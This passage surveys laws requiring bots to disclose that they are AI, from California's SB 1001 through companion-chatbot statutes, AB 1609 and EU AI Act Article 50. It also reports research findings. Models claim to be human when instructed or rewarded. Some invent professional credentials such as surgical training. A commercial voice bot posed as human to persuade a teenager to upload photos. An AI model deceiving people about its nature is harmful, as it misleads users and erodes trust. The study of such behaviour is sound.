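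The debate resumed in 2025, when legislators considered extending the disclosure duty to bots used for any purpose. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), staff answered a new letter from EFF by arguing that a disclosure rule burdens speech less than a ban, since a bot that identifies itself can still talk about anything. They quoted a 2018 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York, which observed that courts review disclosure requirements less strictly and routinely uphold them. But they also quoted a 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California, which held that the First Amendment makes no significant distinction between compelled speech and compelled silence, so a state that wants lenient review of its disclosure rule has to argue for it.

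The committee's staff also argued that text from a generative AI system is further from human expression than the output of older bots. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurring opinion that the First Amendment protects an algorithm that simply carries out a person's expressive choice. She thought it less clear that any human has made such a choice when a company lets a large language model decide what to remove. Applying this to chatbots, the staff reasoned that a programmer who writes fixed answers is speaking through the bot, but that nobody picks the individual sentences a language model generates.

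Barrett's concurrence does not bind other courts, and it concerned the removal of posts, not conversation. The staff also conceded that people who carefully shape a model's output to express their own views may be speaking through it. On Barrett's reasoning, a simple bot that repeats its operator's slogans has a stronger claim to protection than a chatbot that composes its own replies. The argument is therefore least useful for defending SB 1001 against the operators of crude election bots, the kind that prompted the law. Almost six years after SB 1001 took effect, the staff cited no court ruling on it and relied entirely on other cases.

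### Enforcement

SB 1001 contains no penalty and does not say who may enforce it. Legislative staff expected California's Department of Justice to spend tens of thousands of dollars investigating and prosecuting violations, which Schwartz took to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

The most likely way to enforce SB 1001 is through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful business practice and so lets a plaintiff sue over a breach of SB 1001. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can bring these cases. *Siri*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the maximum civil penalty at $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and can seek an injunction and restitution.

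A private suit under SB 1001 would probably fail. California courts ask whether the legislature showed that it intended to create a private right of action, and Schwartz found no sign of that intent in the text or the legislative history. He added that a customer who could prove the intent that SB 1001 requires could probably already sue for fraud by also showing justified reliance on the lie. He wondered whether the law would amount to anything more than "a cumulative obligation not to defraud".

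These remedies work better for sales than for elections. Someone who buys a worthless product because of fake reviews has lost money, but a voter deceived by a bot usually has not. A political volunteer or a foreign government may not be engaged in a business practice. The Russian operators who helped inspire the bill would be as hard to reach under it as under Wu's law, and the state would also have to prove their intent.

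Davis Wright Tremaine expected governments and individuals to try to enforce the law even though intent would be hard to prove. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis describes no prosecution or private suit under it. The committee's amendments to AB 410 would have expressly allowed public prosecutors to sue and set a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

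## Disclosure laws since 2019, from companion chatbots to customer service

SB 1001 dealt with crude automated accounts. Duplex could fool a receptionist only while the talk stayed on bookings, but by 2025, when California legislators returned to the issue, large language models could keep up a conversation on almost any subject.

### Passing as human

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a standard three-party Turing test. They posted the study in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. According to Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026), each judge exchanged written messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people online.

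Judges choosing between a person and a program picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would have produced. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* calls statistically indistinguishable from the human participants. The rate for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was 23%. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did this well only when the researchers told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. In a later round, 205 new participants had fifteen minutes instead of five, and judges still chose GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time.

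Speech was harder to fake. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 volunteers talking with nine voice systems and played the recordings to 397 people online. Depending on the system, listeners took it for a human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular and they lacked breath sounds and fillers, including the "um"s that Google had given Duplex. Someone answering a phone may be worse at detecting a bot, because the listeners knew that some of the speakers were machines and earned points for spotting them, and the systems date from September 2025 or earlier.

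Some companies were already selling voice bots that could deny being machines. In 2024 WIRED tested Bland AI, a San Francisco firm whose bots make and answer calls for sales and customer support. In one demonstration, as NDTV recounts, the bot called a fictional teenager, said it was human and persuaded her to upload photographs of moles on her thigh. But when a man called the number on the company's billboard, the bot that answered acknowledged it was an AI agent.

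### Whether models disclose when asked

Whether a model discloses that it is an AI depends largely on its instructions. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, asked six text models 20 direct questions such as "Are you a human?" When told only to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed almost every time. When told to play a simple character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed less than half the time. When told never to admit to being an AI, all six disclosed less than 1.5% of the time.

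*RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the same British government body, the AI Security Institute, used questions that members of the public had written or spoken. When asked directly, models disclosed that they were AI at rates ranging from 8% to 92% across 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed close to 90% of the time when it had no role to play, but less than 5% of the time when instructed not to in a single sentence. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that seven of eight flagship models claimed to be human even without such an instruction if the task rewarded it.

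Models also disclose less often when given a professional role. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen models where their expertise came from, without asking outright whether they were AI. Nearly every answer disclosed that the model was AI when it had no assigned profession, but only 36.2% did when it was given the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or shop owner. Some models described surgical training they had never had. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%.

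Deployers write these instructions, which supports Wu's choice to put the duty on them. Even an honest deployer needs a fixed notice as well, because the model may not always answer correctly. A scammer will leave the notice off, so Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI regardless of the deployer's instructions. That would help only people who ask. When *RealityTest* put some 750 participants in ambiguous situations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of the replies were direct questions. People asked directly least often in scenarios involving scams, dating and fake social media accounts. Models also disclosed less in deceptive scenarios than in customer service.

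### From the user's intent to the listener's belief

Under SB 1001, a prosecutor must prove what the person using the bot intended. Most of the newer laws instead use a test of what an ordinary person would believe, which a prosecutor can show from the conversation. Hertzberg had dropped a similar test from SB 1001.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) is the clearest example. It bars anyone from using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with a consumer in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice. Anna, the truthful shop chatbot that SB 1001 probably allows without a label, would need one in Maine. The law would not help a restaurant that Duplex calls,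 because the restaurant is not the consumer.

Utah relies mainly on the customer to ask. Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction only after a "clear and unambiguous request". Most of the questions people devised for *RealityTest*, such as "Can we video call?", would probably not count as such a request. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, Utah narrowed the duty in 2025, and the act expires in July 2027 unless legislators renew it.

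In Utah, only licensed occupations must disclose AI use without being asked, and only in "high-risk" exchanges, such as those that collect health data or give legal, financial or medical advice. They must do so at the start of the exchange. A business that discloses at the outset and throughout is safe from enforcement, while others risk fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Under the code, blaming generative AI for an unlawful statement is no defense, which is close to the first of Etzioni's three rules from 2017.

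### Companion chatbots

California enacted its next disclosure law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that they are talking to a human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and repeat the reminder at least every three hours of continuous use. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which makes SB 243 easier for individuals to enforce than SB 1001.

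The reasonable-person test is an awkward fit for companion chatbots. Someone who downloads an app that advertises AI friends already knows they are AI, so the operator may not owe an adult any notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also suggests that a label would change little for such a user. The better argument for a notice is that users can forget they are talking to an AI during a long relationship, a possibility *RealityTest* raises, but a notice at the first message would not address that.

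Eleven other states had passed companion laws by September 2026. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report that those of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect and that the other nine would follow in 2027. All twelve require clear and conspicuous disclosure, but they differ in three respects:

- **Trigger.** Most apply to bots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Every state except Hawaii exempts bots for business purposes.
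- **Timing and repetition.** Some states require notice at the start, and others want repeated or constant notices in long conversations. Several set stricter rules for minors.
- **False claims.** Washington requires providers to stop a bot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states do so only for minors.

All twelve also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, a danger that has little to do with mistaking a bot for a human. Several forbid bots to pose as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends the ban to other licensed professionals, including doctors and lawyers. These bans directly address the invented credentials in Diep's results.

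### AB 410, the general rule that stalled

While these laws covered particular uses of bots, Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to write a rule for nearly all uses. Her bill, AB 410, introduced on 4 February 2025, would have amended SB 1001 so that it no longer covered only deception meant to drive sales or influence votes. The 3 April version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about its identity.

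The first duty is close to Wu's requirement that automated processes say "I am a robot", and the third is close to his ban. But AB 410 defined a bot as an account or application that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being", so an airline's automatic delay notice would not have needed a label. Unlike SB 1001, the bill would have applied to the false rumours after the Parkland shooting, if they came from accounts that seemed human. It would also have applied to the poetry bots that EFF defended in 2018.

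The April amendments fixed some careless drafting. They moved the duties from the bot itself to the person using it and added enforcement by public prosecutors. They also required disclosure when the bot first communicates, rather than "before any interaction takes place", because a bot can't disclose anything without interacting. Elsewhere, the bill described a bot's posts as not the work of "a human being", which would have closed a possible loophole for companies in SB 1001.

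The duty to answer truthfully would have mattered most for language models. A company that told its bot to deny being an AI would have broken the law once the bot did so. The Assembly passed the bill, but on 29 August 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee held it without sending it to the full Senate.

### AB 1609 and customer service

The following year California passed a narrower rule for customer service. In the British survey behind *RealityTest*, 62.6% of respondents had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, and most of the incidents they described involved customer service.

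The governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, eight years to the day after SB 1001. The Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include call-centre staff, sponsored the bill, and its author, Assembly Member Rick Chavez Zbur, called it the Right to Human Customer Service Act. Concern about impersonation did little to motivate it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), opens by observing that chatbots have become more common "and everybody hates them".

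GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. They may not represent that a customer service chatbot is human, whatever their motive and whether or not anyone believes them. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". The June analysis had given this standard as "would be misled", so the enacted wording is probably easier for a prosecutor to meet.

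The business must give the notice in the same medium as the conversation, so a notice on its website does not cover a telephone call. Like SB 1001, the law does not specify when the business must give the notice, although one given too late may not count as clear and conspicuous.

Most of the text concerns access to human agents. During business hours, customers must have a simple way to ask for one on every platform the business uses for customer service. The business must make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes each and an hour in total. A business can meet these good-faith duties by following commercially reasonable standards, but that leniency does not apply to the disclosure rules.

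Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and the text expressly denies a private right of action. Companies are not liable for failures that result from emergencies or events beyond their control. The law also exempts:

- telephone and water services that comply with specified state utility rules;
- lines solely for employees or other businesses;
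- hospitals, when they communicate about health care or its administration;
- consumer reporting agencies.

An early version of the bill applied the disclosure rules to anyone operating a customer service chatbot in California and required large online businesses to provide a human within five minutes, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Legislators later raised the limit to 15 minutes and confined the whole bill to large businesses. They also dropped a complaints process and the Attorney General's power to write regulations.

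Industry groups still opposed it, including the state's bankers and its Chamber of Commerce, but the objections in the committee's analysis concern staffing, not disclosure. Internet Works, a trade association, argued that deadlines would push agents to hurry, that telephone support can be less secure than online tools, and that companies would abandon useful chatbots to avoid hiring people. The first argument is plausible, since the law's standard is how long customers wait, not whether anyone solves their problem. The other two are weaker because the final text doesn't require companies to add telephone support, and a company that removed its chatbot would still have to provide human agents on its other channels. The association also complained that free apps would face the same rules, but the definition of services already excluded those with a free option.

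### Federal bills and state laws

According to the committee's analysis, federal efforts to guarantee access to a human had failed as of June 2026. In 2025 two senators proposed that call-centre agents immediately disclose where they are and whether they are AI, and transfer customers to an American call centre on request. Another Senate bill, the GUARD Act of October 2025, would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, and would forbid them to claim to be human, much as AB 410 would have.

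Other federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and states kept legislating. Most of the companion chatbot laws, and AB 1609, came after the order.

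### The European rule

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the enacted rules. It applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or market it under their own name. They must design any system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this is "obvious" to someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, given the circumstances. It also exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

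Under the California laws, a prosecutor or plaintiff has to show that people would be misled, or are likely to be. The European rule requires disclosure by default, so a provider that doesn't disclose has to argue that disclosure was unnecessary. The rule also protects anyone the system talks to, not only customers, so it would cover a restaurant employee who answers a call from Duplex. It binds providers, which puts the duty closer to developers, the group that Gausen and colleagues want to act. It probably doesn't cover a script that pastes forged comments into a government website, since the script may be neither an AI system nor in direct contact with a person.

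The Act set Article 50 to apply from 2 August 2026, and *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, still gives that date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would have given existing systems longer to meet a separate duty to mark synthetic content, but would not have postponed Article 50(1).

| Rule | Who is bound | Trigger | Context | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
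| Wu's proposal (2017) | Whoever deploys the program | Ban: hiding its identity to pose as human. Disclosure: any automated process | Any | No penalty specified |
| SB 1001 (in force since 2019) | Anyone using a bot online with people in California | Intent to mislead about its identity in order to deceive about content | Sales and elections | No penalty of its own; mainly public prosecutors, under the Unfair Competition Law |
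| SB 243 (in force since 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Companionship | Private right of action, with at least $1,000 per violation |
| AB 1609 (from 2027) | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | Ban: any claim that the bot is human. Notice: a reasonable person is likely to be misled | Customer service, including sales | Public prosecutors only; up to $5,000, then $10,000 |
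| Article 50(1) (from August 2026) | Providers of AI systems | Direct interaction with people, unless the AI is obvious | Any, except authorized crime detection | National authorities; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
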